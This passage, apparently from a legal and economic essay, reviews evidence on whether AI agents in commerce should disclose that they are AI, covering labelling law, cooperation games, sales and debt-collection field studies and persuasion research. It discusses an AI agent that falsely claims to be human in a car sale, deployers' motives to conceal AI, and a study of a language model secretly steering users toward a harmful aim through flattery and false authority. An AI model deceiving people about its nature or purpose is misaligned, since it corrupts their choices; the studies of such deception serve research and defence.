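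An older Chinese rule, the provisions on "deep synthesis" in force since January 2023, fits better. A provider of services that imitate a person in conversation or writing must label the output conspicuously if the public might otherwise be confused or misled. Article 18 also prohibits anyone from using technical means to remove or hide the label. This prohibition covers a dealership that removes the label from software it bought, whereas Article 50(1) of the EU Act may not.

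A missing label would still not void the car sale. Article 153 of China's Civil Code voids acts that violate mandatory provisions of laws or administrative regulations, but the deep synthesis provisions are departmental rules, which rank below both. The seller's better argument is fraud by concealment, for which she must show that the dealership had a duty to tell her the truth. She can cite the labelling rule as a source of that duty, but like Article 50(1) it binds the provider, so it helps her most if the dealership runs its own system.

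## Laboratory games in which people learn their partner is a machine

Several legal rules, including those on misrepresentation and misleading omissions, depend on whether someone would have acted differently had they known they were dealing with an AI. Economists and psychologists have tested a similar question by paying people to play simple games, telling some that their partner is a machine, and comparing the choices.

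### The prisoner's dilemma

In the most common game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, paid their players these points, each worth 8 pence:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 30, partner gets 30 | You get 0, partner gets 37 |
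| You defect | You get 37, partner gets 0 | You get 17, partner gets 17 |

You earn more by defecting whether your partner cooperates (37 instead of 30) or defects (17 instead of 0). But if both players defect, each gets 17, when they could have had 30 by cooperating.

Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can retaliate. In this version each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a player could expect four more rounds on average. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, you gain 7 points now by defecting but lose 13 in every later round, an expected loss of 52. Against such a partner, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least 35 per cent. Two players who both expect defection can also get stuck earning 17 points each per round, so the outcome depends a good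 deal on what they expect of each other. The label "AI" could change that expectation, or it could change how much a player minds taking advantage of the partner.

### Separating the partner from the label

If people cooperate less with a bot than with a human, the bot may have played badly, or people may treat bots differently regardless of how the bots play. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to separately vary what the partner is and what people believe it is. The label effect is the change in people's behaviour caused by being told that their partner is AI, with the partner's conduct held constant.

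Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each played at least 50 rounds, and the researchers lied to about half of them about their partner:

- 170 people played a human and knew it.
- 180 people played a human and believed it was a bot.
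- 188 people played a bot and knew it.
- 160 people played a bot and believed it was a human.

The last group was in much the same position as the seller in version three, where Sam answers that it is human. The bot, which could not hold a conversation, ran a learning algorithm called S++ that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long runs of defection.

People who played bots cooperated 46 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for people who played humans. Labelling the partner as a bot made no significant difference in the first round, but in the second and third rounds people cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, whatever those partners had done so far. Over the whole game, bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did, mostly because cooperation between humans declined while the bots kept it steady. When bots were identified,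 cooperation with them was about ten percentage points lower, which eliminated their advantage.

As an attempted remedy, the researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people seem to do better if they treat the bot like a human. This advice had essentially no effect.

People's reaction to the label probably explains only part of the ten-point loss, because S++ adapts to how people play. Its target payoff fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, and a lower target made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Over 50 rounds, people's reaction to the label and the bot's reaction to people could therefore reinforce each other. The early rounds are better evidence of the label's own effect, because the researchers' analysis of them accounted for how often the partner had already cooperated. A business that deploys a bot would care more about the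 total loss.

### Honesty and joint gains

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues infer a trade-off between honesty and efficiency. People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so a bot that hides its nature may leave both sides better off. They point out that people can't consent to this case by case, because asking for their consent would reveal that they are dealing with a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some situations.

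The researchers compare a policy of hiding bots to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. But the jury has accepted the screen, while the seller doesn't know that anything is hidden from her. They concede that hiding a bot is harder to justify than a blind audition, which serves fairness as well as efficiency. Nature Middle East (2019) quoted Mittelstadt, who favoured a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

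A fall in joint gains also doesn't show who bears the loss. Under the payoffs in the table, a person who learns that a partner that always cooperates is a bot, and switches to defection, gets 37 points instead of 30, while the bot gets 0 instead of 30. The total falls from 60 to 37, but she is better off. She loses only if the bot retaliates, as S++ did. In a single deal like the car sale, the deployer could therefore bear the whole loss from disclosure. That gives him a motive to hide the AI, but he can hardly claim to do so for the seller's benefit.

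### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they don't mind exploiting them. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested both explanations in nine experiments. The most revealing used a trust game. Player one can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or trust player two with the decision. Player two chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for player one. She already knows her partner has trusted her, so mistrust can't explain a selfish choice.

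The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human players had in the same role. Most people in the role of player two expected their partner to cooperate, whether the partner was a human (79 per cent) or the AI (83 per cent). But while 75 per cent of them cooperated with a human partner, only 34 per cent cooperated with the AI.

In another game, the stag hunt, a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. In this game, 86 per cent of people cooperated with a human and 80 per cent with the AI, a difference that was not significant. People therefore treated the AI worse mainly when they stood to gain from it, which fits exploitation better than mistrust or a wish to beat the machine.

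*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports a much smaller gap in a prisoner's dilemma, where 52 per cent cooperated with humans and 49 per cent with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. People's motives for defecting still differed. In 70.5 per cent of defections against a human, they expected the human to defect too, while those who defected against an AI were more often exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate.

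The results of the trust game also vary by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the 2021 experiments with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of the original 604 Americans. The table gives the percentage who made the cooperative choice.

| Decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
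|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: player one trusts | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust game: player two returns the trust | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit AI, though possibly less than Americans did, but they found no significant difference between how people in Japan treated humans and AI. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the ten-point gap in the second row could still be real, but it is far smaller than the American gap. People who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt in Japan, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. A court that asks how an average person would react to learning that they were dealing with an AI might therefore need evidence from its own country.

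### When a language model decides for a real person

Sam always acts for a human or a company that gains or loses by the deal. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested this arrangement in five games with 2,905 people, mostly similar to the British population in age, gender and education. ChatGPT could decide for one player, who kept the winnings. In some conditions, the player's partner made two choices, one in case a human decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In others, the player could delegate secretly, so the partner made one choice without knowing who would decide.

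People treated ChatGPT worse than they treated a human in all five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 per cent cooperated with a human and 49 per cent with ChatGPT. In the trust game, 74 per cent trusted a human and 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT. People who had used ChatGPT before treated it no better, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the result. However, the design may exaggerate the gap, because asking the same person to decide how to treat a human and an AI side by side suggests that the difference should matter.

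One of the five was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 units of money and the second accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People offered an average of 4.81 units when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. The least they would accept averaged 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human.

These shifts are small. Suppose the car seller would have accepted as little as $7,000 and the private man would have paid up to $7,500, leaving $500 to divide. A shift of the same proportion as the drop in offers would give the seller another $14, because people bargain harder when they know they are dealing with a machine. Real haggling takes several rounds, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

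When players didn't know whether their partner or an AI would decide, they behaved as if they were dealing with a human, even though they knew their partner might delegate and expected many players to do so. A general warning that AI may be involved may therefore have little effect, which supports the European Commission's view that a line on a website about the use of AI is not enough. Deployers might prefer a vague notice for the same reason, since it lets them mention AI while people go on treating their agent as a person. Players delegated slightly more often when they could do it secretly, 41 per cent of the time against 38 per cent.

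Average expected earnings in both the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game were higher with an openly identified ChatGPT than with no AI, even though people treated it worse. This was because ChatGPT always cooperated in the first game and made generous offers in the second. The result weakens the case for concealment, though a deployer who wants to buy a car cheaply may not want such a generous agent.

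### Partners that can talk

The bots in the 2019 experiment could only choose moves, while Sam can explain itself and make promises. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities play the repeated game set out above. Most played against GPT-5.2 and were told so in the instructions. Without chatting, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Players who could chat with another human before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI.

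That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, which made it a more reliable partner than many humans. Nobody received a false label, and no humans played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show whether a silent AI would have done worse than a silent human. It does show that people who know they are dealing with an AI may cooperate with it at a very high rate, at least when it talks and keeps its word.

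Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, came closer to isolating the effect of the machine label. "Machine penalty" is the usual term for people cooperating less with machines than with humans. The 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers gave language-model agents one of three personas. Selfish agents looked after themselves, cooperative agents tried to help the human, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint one, with a slight preference for their own.

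People who knew that they faced a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as humans cooperated with one another, but they broke their own promises more often than they did with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents never broke a promise and the fair ones occasionally did. The personas also differed in how they negotiated, so it would be risky to conclude that an honest agent should sometimes break its word. A deployer bound by a contract could not follow that advice anyway.

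The researchers then repeated the experiment without telling people what their partner was, and the key results did not change. With fair agents, disclosure apparently did little or no harm to cooperation. If people still cooperated less with the cooperative agents when there was no label, the agents' behaviour explains that result better than the label does. This second experiment resembles version one of the car sale, where Sam stays silent, whereas the false labels of 2019 resemble version three. A deployer could therefore do as well by disclosing as by staying silent, but worse than by lying.

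### Groups, rewards and punishments

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three humans and one bot play a public-goods game. They told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, so each did best by keeping everything, although the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

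The 236 participants gave more when they or the rest of their group had given more in the previous round. Average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens depending on the label. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens, but not one of three or four, which would still be noticeable given that people typically gave around 40.

A more serious problem in applying this to a sale is that players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had contributed. Even a bot that never gave anything didn't significantly reduce what the humans gave, so labeling the fourth player as an AI was unlikely to matter. Anyone who held back tokens to spite the AI would also have hurt the two other humans in the group.

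Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with that of Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found a clear machine penalty in groups where people believed all their partners were machines. Allowing punishment increased cooperation with machines, but only rewards and punishment together closed the gap with humans. In commerce, the threat of a lawsuit and the prospect of a good review play similar roles, so the penalty might be smaller there than in games without rewards or punishment.

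### Why the results differ

In an October review, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. This fits the experiments above, but it isn't independent confirmation, because two of the three also ran the public-goods study and the review discusses the literature without pooling the results.

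The number of partners and the feedback players get explain part of the variation in results. In the trust game, player two knows exactly whose trust she is abusing and that no other human will suffer. In a repeated game with one partner, she can watch what it does, and its good conduct may come to matter more than the fact that it is labelled a machine. In a group where players see only totals, she can't tell exactly whose trust she is abusing or watch what each partner does.

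How people treat a machine partner also depends on who receives its earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that the instructions in more than 160 studies differed drastically on this point. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, players treated a machine considerably better if they knew that a human would get its earnings than if they knew nobody would. When the instructions didn't mention the earnings, players showed little concern for the machine.

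If that carries over to commerce, an agent that says whom it is acting for may get better treatment than one that says only that it is an AI. A seller who reads "I'm an AI assistant buying this car for Daniel, who lives in your town" is reminded that anything she conceals will hurt a person. This could give deployers a selfish reason to make the fuller disclosure that the European Commission wants. The fuller disclosure may not remove the penalty, since players in the ChatGPT games knew that a person would get the money and still cooperated less.

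### From games to contracts

The prisoner's dilemma arises because the players' promises don't bind them. A contract changes the payoffs. If a court made anyone who defected against a cooperating partner pay more than 7 points in damages, doing so would no longer be profitable. The games are therefore weak evidence of whether people would honour a contract with a disclosed AI agent. They are more relevant to conduct that a contract doesn't control well, such as how hard the seller haggles or whether she mentions that the clutch is wearing out. If people feel less guilty about exploiting machines, sellers may keep more from a Sam that identifies itself as an AI, though none of these experiments tested that.

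The stakes were also tiny. Players in the American trust game could win at most $2, and nobody knows whether a person who cheats an AI out of that amount would do the same over a $7,400 car. Higher stakes make selfishness more tempting, but they also give people more reason to think about who they are dealing with.

The games are also weak evidence that a seller would have refused the deal, because in most of them nobody can refuse to play. The closest equivalent is in the trust game, where player one can stop at once, which resembles declining to deal. Americans were as willing to trust the AI as they were to trust a human, but the mostly British players in the ChatGPT experiment were 12 percentage points less willing to trust the AI than a human.

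Cooperation in that experiment's prisoner's dilemma dropped from 56 to 49 per cent, so most people may well have made the same choice either way. Those who changed their minds generally became more selfish. That fits a seller who says she would have held out for more money better than one who says she would never have sold to a machine. Field studies of selling and debt collection come closer to testing the second claim, because real customers can hang up.

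## Disclosure in selling, debt collection, advice and persuasion

### Loan-renewal calls

In the best-known field experiment on disclosure, a financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers and offered to renew their loans. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly divided the customers into six groups. Proficient employees called one group, inexperienced employees called another, and a voice bot with a tightly structured script called the other four. The bot never identified itself as a bot to the first of these four groups. It did identify itself to the second before the conversation, to the third after the conversation, and to the fourth after the customer had decided.

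When the bot did not identify itself as a bot, it sold as many renewals as proficient employees and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 per cent. So for every 100 renewals the undisclosed bot sold, the disclosed bot would have sold about 20 to the same number of customers, and inexperienced employees about 25.

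Customers who heard the notice were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The result held when the researchers checked for unanswered calls and hang-ups. Many of these customers therefore seem to have doubted the bot's ability, which is different from objecting on principle to dealing with a machine. Refusing a loan renewal hurt them if the offer was good, but some may have been better off without it.

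Sales fell less when customers were told later that they were dealing with a bot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, attributes the lost sales to customer pushback, and customers can't push back before they are told. A customer who is told after the pitch but before deciding can still refuse, although the bot has already benefited from passing for a person. Disclosure after the decision comes too late for the customer to refuse. The EU's AI Act rules out both delays.

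The size of the effect partly reflects when the experiment was run. Luo and colleagues found a weaker reaction among customers who had used AI before, and such customers are now much more common. The bot also read from a script, so customers told it was a machine had good reason to expect little from it. The experiment is still valuable because it varied the notice while keeping the bot the same, which most newer field studies do not do.

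### From purchase rates to inducement

Unless there was fraud, a misled customer generally has to show that she would not have made the same contract otherwise. An experiment can't observe this directly, because each customer gets only one call. But every customer belongs to one of four types.

| Type of customer | Buys if the bot stays silent | Buys if the bot discloses first |
|---|---|---|
| Buys either way | Yes | Yes |
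| Deterred by the notice | Yes | No |
| Attracted by the notice | No | Yes |
| Never buys | No | No |

Chance decided who got which call, so each group should contain roughly the same mix of types. Suppose that a notice only ever deters people, so that nobody belongs to the third type. Let S be the purchase rate when the bot stays silent and D the rate when it discloses first. S includes the customers who buy either way and those whom a notice would deter, while D includes only those who buy either way. The deterred customers therefore make up S − D of all customers. As a share of the people who bought from the silent bot, they are:

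(S − D) / S = 1 − D / S

In the loan experiment, the renewal rate with the disclosed bot was at most 20.3 per cent of the rate with the silent bot. So at least 79.7 per cent of the customers who renewed with the silent bot would have refused if they had heard the notice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 customers renewed with the silent bot. About 20 of another 1,000 would have renewed with the disclosed bot, so about 80 of the first 100 would have refused.

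If the notice attracts some customers, assuming that it attracts none can only make the estimate too low, apart from the ordinary sampling error in any experiment. Suppose five of the 20 who renewed with the disclosed bot did so only because it was honest or because they prefer machines. Then only 15 customers per 1,000 buy either way, and the notice would have deterred 85 of the 100 who bought without it.

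The experiment alone doesn't prove that a particular customer of the silent bot was induced to renew, even if the bot made a false statement. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and 80 per cent is well over half, but that figure describes a group and the court has to decide about one person. A customer who talks to AI every day reacts less to a notice than the average customer does, and one who has just complained to her bank about its chatbot probably reacts more. The experiment doesn't show which of the 100 buyers were the 20 who would have renewed anyway.

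A rule based only on averages would also treat individuals badly. It would let all 100 of these buyers cancel, including the 20 whom the notice would not have deterred. Where a notice deterred only 30 per cent of buyers, the rule would let nobody cancel, not even that 30 per cent. American judges have long been reluctant to decide cases on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and only one company had a franchise to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the likelihood that the bus belonged to that company was not enough to prove that it did.

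The comparison in the experiment also differs from the one in most lawsuits. The silent bot made no false statement about itself, whereas in version three of the car sale the seller asks and Sam lies. People who ask probably care more than people who don't, so an average over all customers may understate how many of those who ask would have refused the deal. The seller's question, and anything she said about why she asked, is better evidence about her than other people's purchase rates.

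Averages are more useful in consumer-protection law, which uses the reasonable or average consumer as its standard. If a notice deters four in five buyers, a regulator can fairly say that the information matters to the average consumer. If it deterred far fewer, that claim would be open to dispute, because most consumers would have made the same choice with or without the notice.

### Newer voice and sales agents

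*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) came closest to repeating the loan experiment, but found a far smaller effect. A voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. When the bot said at the start that it was a bot, the probability that a driver responded fell by around 11 per cent. If that is a relative fall, disclosure would have deterred about 11 of every 100 drivers who would otherwise have responded.

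The gap between 80 and 11 per cent is partly due to the calls' different purposes. A driver who needs a load has a reason to listen to a dispatcher, human or bot, while a customer who gets an unexpected sales call is often looking for a reason to hang up. Responding to a call also commits a driver to much less than renewing a loan commits a borrower. The two figures therefore do not show that people lost most of their dislike of bots between 2019 and 2026. The truck-driver manuscript dates from 2022, so its bot was also older than current voice agents.

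The experiment on truck drivers also tested how the bot spoke. Interjections and filler words, such as "oh" and "um", raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6 per cent, the length of conversations by 24.9 per cent and the probability that a driver intended to accept an order by 10.1 per cent. Outcomes still improved when the bot also disclosed that it was a bot, so Xu and colleagues suggest that speaking like a human can offset the negative effect of disclosure.

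A deployer who fears losing customers can therefore disclose at the start of the call and still have the software use filler words. This is somewhat uncomfortable, because software says "um" only to sound like a person. After a notice, the filler words give the driver no false information about who is calling, though they may help him forget the notice. If there was no notice, they are much like the invented typing errors that could amount to a false claim to be human.

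More recent evidence comes from a company that sells an AI sales agent called Javo. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a test of Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Every conversation with Javo included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites where human staff already answered live chats, 11.26 per cent of the visitors who wrote to Javo made a purchase or took a similar step, such as booking, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who wrote to a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with a person.

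That result differs greatly from the loan experiment, in which disclosure made a bot sell about a fifth as much as proficient staff. But the comparison counts only visitors who sent at least one message, so it leaves out anyone who saw that the assistant was an AI and closed the window. A second comparison counts every visitor, whether or not they used the chat. Revenue per visitor was 10 per cent higher on average with Javo than with no agent, with a margin of error running from about 5 to 15 per cent. An openly identified agent therefore gained more business than it drove away. It is unknown whether an agent that didn't disclose it was an AI would have gained even more, because Tannenbaum did not vary the notice.

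He did vary the model. Among visitors who wrote to an agent, Javo's rate of purchases and similar steps was 21.6 per cent higher than that of a general-purpose AI model with the same interface and notice. How well an agent sells can thus matter a good deal even after customers know it is an AI. The results deserve some caution because Tannenbaum works for the seller of the product, and shoppers who open a chat on a shop's website are easier to please than people who get a cold call.

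Comparisons between a chatbot and no service at all are even less informative about disclosure. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer. In one, some of the 44,614 consumers got a chatbot and others got an automatic reply saying that no customer service was available. According to Tannenbaum, a field experiment of this kind on a retail platform raised sales by 16.3 per cent. A shop with nobody to answer questions at night has little to lose by disclosing that it uses a chatbot, because customers would otherwise get no answer.

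### Debt collectors that borrowers could recognise

Debt collection is harder than selling because it asks people to do something unpleasant. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. In the sample scripts, the AI caller gives the lender's name and the amount due but never says it is an AI. It didn't really need to, because borrowers could easily tell from its synthetic voice that it wasn't human.

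In the main experiment, the lender randomly assigned borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time to two groups. Humans called the first group throughout. AI callers handled the second group through the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. The table gives the amount collected as a percentage of the overdue payment, with later payments discounted slightly.

| Days past due | AI callers first, then humans | Humans throughout |
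|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 360 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

Humans closed most of the gap within days but never closed it completely. The lender left debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding almost entirely to AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which humans took over by the sixth day. After a year, the lender had collected 82.8 per cent of the overdue amount on the smaller debts and 87.5 per cent on the larger ones.

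In the first call that each borrower answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also more likely to break it. Players in one of the cooperation games also broke more promises to machines than to people, so this may be a fairly general habit.

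Part of the gap must come from the software's limits. It sorted what borrowers said into seven categories and ended the call if none fitted. An upgrade in 2021 raised the amount it collected in the first five days by three percentage points, which suggests a modern voice agent would do better still. But the borrowers' attitude probably mattered too. The shortfall from a weekend call or an inexperienced human caller disappeared within a few days, while borrowers whom an AI had called first were still one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the following 12 months.

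Another lender got the opposite result when borrowers did not know they were dealing with AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments in which AI agents collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human employees, but only when the lender's instructions about emotion suited the borrower. Suitable instructions were to be friendly to people who were slightly late and negative to people who were repeatedly late. When the instructions were unsuitable, the agents did worse than the employees because they followed them rigidly.

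Neither study compared a disclosed agent with a hidden one, and the lenders, software and instructions also differed between the studies, so the difference in results can't be attributed to hiding the AI. Concealment could still plausibly help an AI collector that expresses anger, since anger puts more pressure on someone who believes a real person is angry with her. The lender would then have a strong motive not to disclose that the collector is an AI.

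If the borrower pays a debt she already owed, a court would not return the money, however the lender got her to pay. Misrepresentation becomes relevant if the AI agent persuades her to accept something new, such as a repayment plan with extra fees. She could then argue that she agreed because the agent had told her it was human and she felt ashamed to refuse a person. The figures on promises make that argument believable, though they do not prove it in her case.

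### Job interviews with an announced AI

Applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines reacted very differently. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The agent immediately told applicants that it was an AI, and also told them that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide whether to hire them.

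Applicants who spoke to the AI got a job offer in 9.73 per cent of cases, against 8.70 per cent for those who spoke to a human, and were 17 per cent more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the quality of the AI's interviews, which covered more of the required topics and drew out more information that recruiters could use. Applicants found the AI less natural, but in a survey they rated its interviews about as highly overall as those with humans. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.30 per cent of those who spoke to the AI, against 5.98 per cent of those who spoke to a human. About 14 per cent of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so these answers are less reliable than the hiring figures.

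Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI. This is unusually direct evidence about refusal, since they knew they were dealing with an AI and gave up a chance of a job by leaving. The 5 per cent figure may be a better guide to a claim such as "I would never have dealt with a machine" than the fall in loan renewals, which reflected both principled refusal and doubts about the bot's competence. It is probably too low for the car seller, though, because an applicant who needs work has a strong reason to put up with an interviewer she dislikes, while the seller can wait for the next buyer.

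When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. The AI agent itself called applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, which may have raised this figure somewhat. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. Some may have expected a machine to judge them less harshly, even though a human would make the decision.

Jabarian and Henkel did not test an AI that kept quiet about being one, so their experiment can't measure how much disclosure hurt the interviews, if at all. But a firm that claims it must hide its AI for the conversation to work would have to explain why tens of thousands of interviews worked well with disclosure. The assurance that a human would make the decision may have helped, and a deployer whose agent decides everything by itself could not honestly give it.

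### Advice, opinions and emotional support

In the field studies, people mainly had to decide whether to buy, pay or apply. Advice raises a different problem, because people may judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that people are often more sceptical of a message with an AI label than of the same message under a human's name. In one experiment it describes, participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advantage disappeared when the researchers identified it as the source.

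That experiment can support either side of the argument over disclosure, because people's willingness to act on the model's advice doesn't show whether the advice was better or only more fluent. If it was better, the label led people to undervalue it, but if fluency was its only advantage, the label helped them correct for that.

But labels don't always weaken persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The message changed opinions by about the same amount in all three groups. The result did not depend on people's age, education, political party, knowledge of the policy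 or experience with AI.

The label "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI" and may have cancelled some of the usual scepticism. The participants also read a single message about a policy that probably didn't affect them personally, and they could weigh its arguments without relying on the author. A patient who asks whether a lump is serious can't check the answer in the same way, so the adviser's identity should matter more to her.

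Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers measure. Several studies in the survey asked people which message they preferred. For example, people preferred vaccine messages from a public health authority to ones with an AI label, and they were slightly less keen on political arguments once they knew an algorithm had written them. But a person can dislike the source of an argument and still be persuaded by it. The survey also mentions experiments in which a label did little harm to messages that matched the reader's personality. If tailoring makes a message persuasive whatever its label, disclosure protects people least from the AI agents that have the most information about them.

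Telling people that an AI wrote a supportive reply can make them feel less heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that people who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading replies from an AI than after reading replies from other people, but the same replies made them feel less heard if they believed an AI had written them. The loss seems real even though the words were identical, because someone who wants to be heard wants a listener. Hiding the AI would preserve the feeling of being heard only by letting people falsely believe that a person had listened.

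Concealment may also lead people to reveal more than they intended. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports on an experiment with this result, and says the researchers do not recommend deceiving people. A seller who thinks she is chatting with a friendly neighbour might mention that she is moving abroad on Friday and needs the money. If she would have kept this from a machine that records everything and uses it to set its next offer, her false belief has weakened her bargaining position. Some people, however, confide more easily in a machine because it can't judge them.

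In a series of experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann found a related penalty for using AI in one's own work: others trusted people less when they admitted it, and less still when somebody else exposed it. The private buyer of a hatchback therefore has a reason to keep quiet about his assistant if he expects never to be caught, and a reason to mention it if he thinks the seller may find out. A dealership that runs Sam in thousands of conversations should expect to be found out eventually.

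### Concealed purpose

A person can know that she is talking to an AI without knowing what it is trying to make her do. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked for advice from a language model that secretly pursued a harmful aim of its own and tried to move their beliefs towards it. The participants already knew that they were using an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice saying so.

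This partial knowledge did not protect them. Some participants used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted the conversation with a warning, marked manipulative passages such as flattery or false appeals to authority, and explained the hidden aim each one served. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than those of participants without the interface. They also considered the advice more biased and the model less reliable.

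The comparison doesn't show which part of the interface helped participants resist. Knowing the hidden aim may have been enough, or they may have needed each trick pointed out as it happened. Some may also have resisted because a warning made it obvious what the researchers expected. The researchers had written the hidden aim themselves, so they could reveal it in the interface. Users of a commercial adviser would have to rely on the deployer to disclose, for instance, that it earns a commission on the recommended pension.

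Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in laws that require only a notice about AI. When an AI gives advice, its purpose is often more important to disclose than the fact that it is an AI. A bank could put "You are chatting with an AI" above every message and leave the customer to assume that the AI is neutral. She might even trust it more because of the notice, since people know that salesmen work on commission and may suppose that software doesn't.

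In haggling, by contrast, people usually know what the agent wants but not that it is an AI. The car seller knows that Sam, who is texting her, wants a low price, but she doesn't know that Sam is software. Sometimes both the agent's purpose and its nature are hidden, as when an AI agent working for the buyer poses as an independent valuer and tells her that her car is worth $7,400. A notice that the valuer is an AI would still leave her believing that it is independent, which is the more expensive mistake. The European Commission's view is that agents should also say whom they act for, which would correct both false beliefs.

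### When people distrust an AI and use it anyway

Many surveys ask whether people trust AI less when they know AI is involved. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is how far people act on what the AI tells them, and one can fall without the other. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students that illustrate this. Each student compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems, first without labels and then with labels that were sometimes swapped.

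The students trusted teaching assistants and other human experts more than AI, which they described as bad at mathematics and prone to making things up. But they avoided asking the experts because they feared looking stupid or didn't want to bother them. They used AI instead because it was private and always available. One student admitted using it "way more than I probably should", and another said there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

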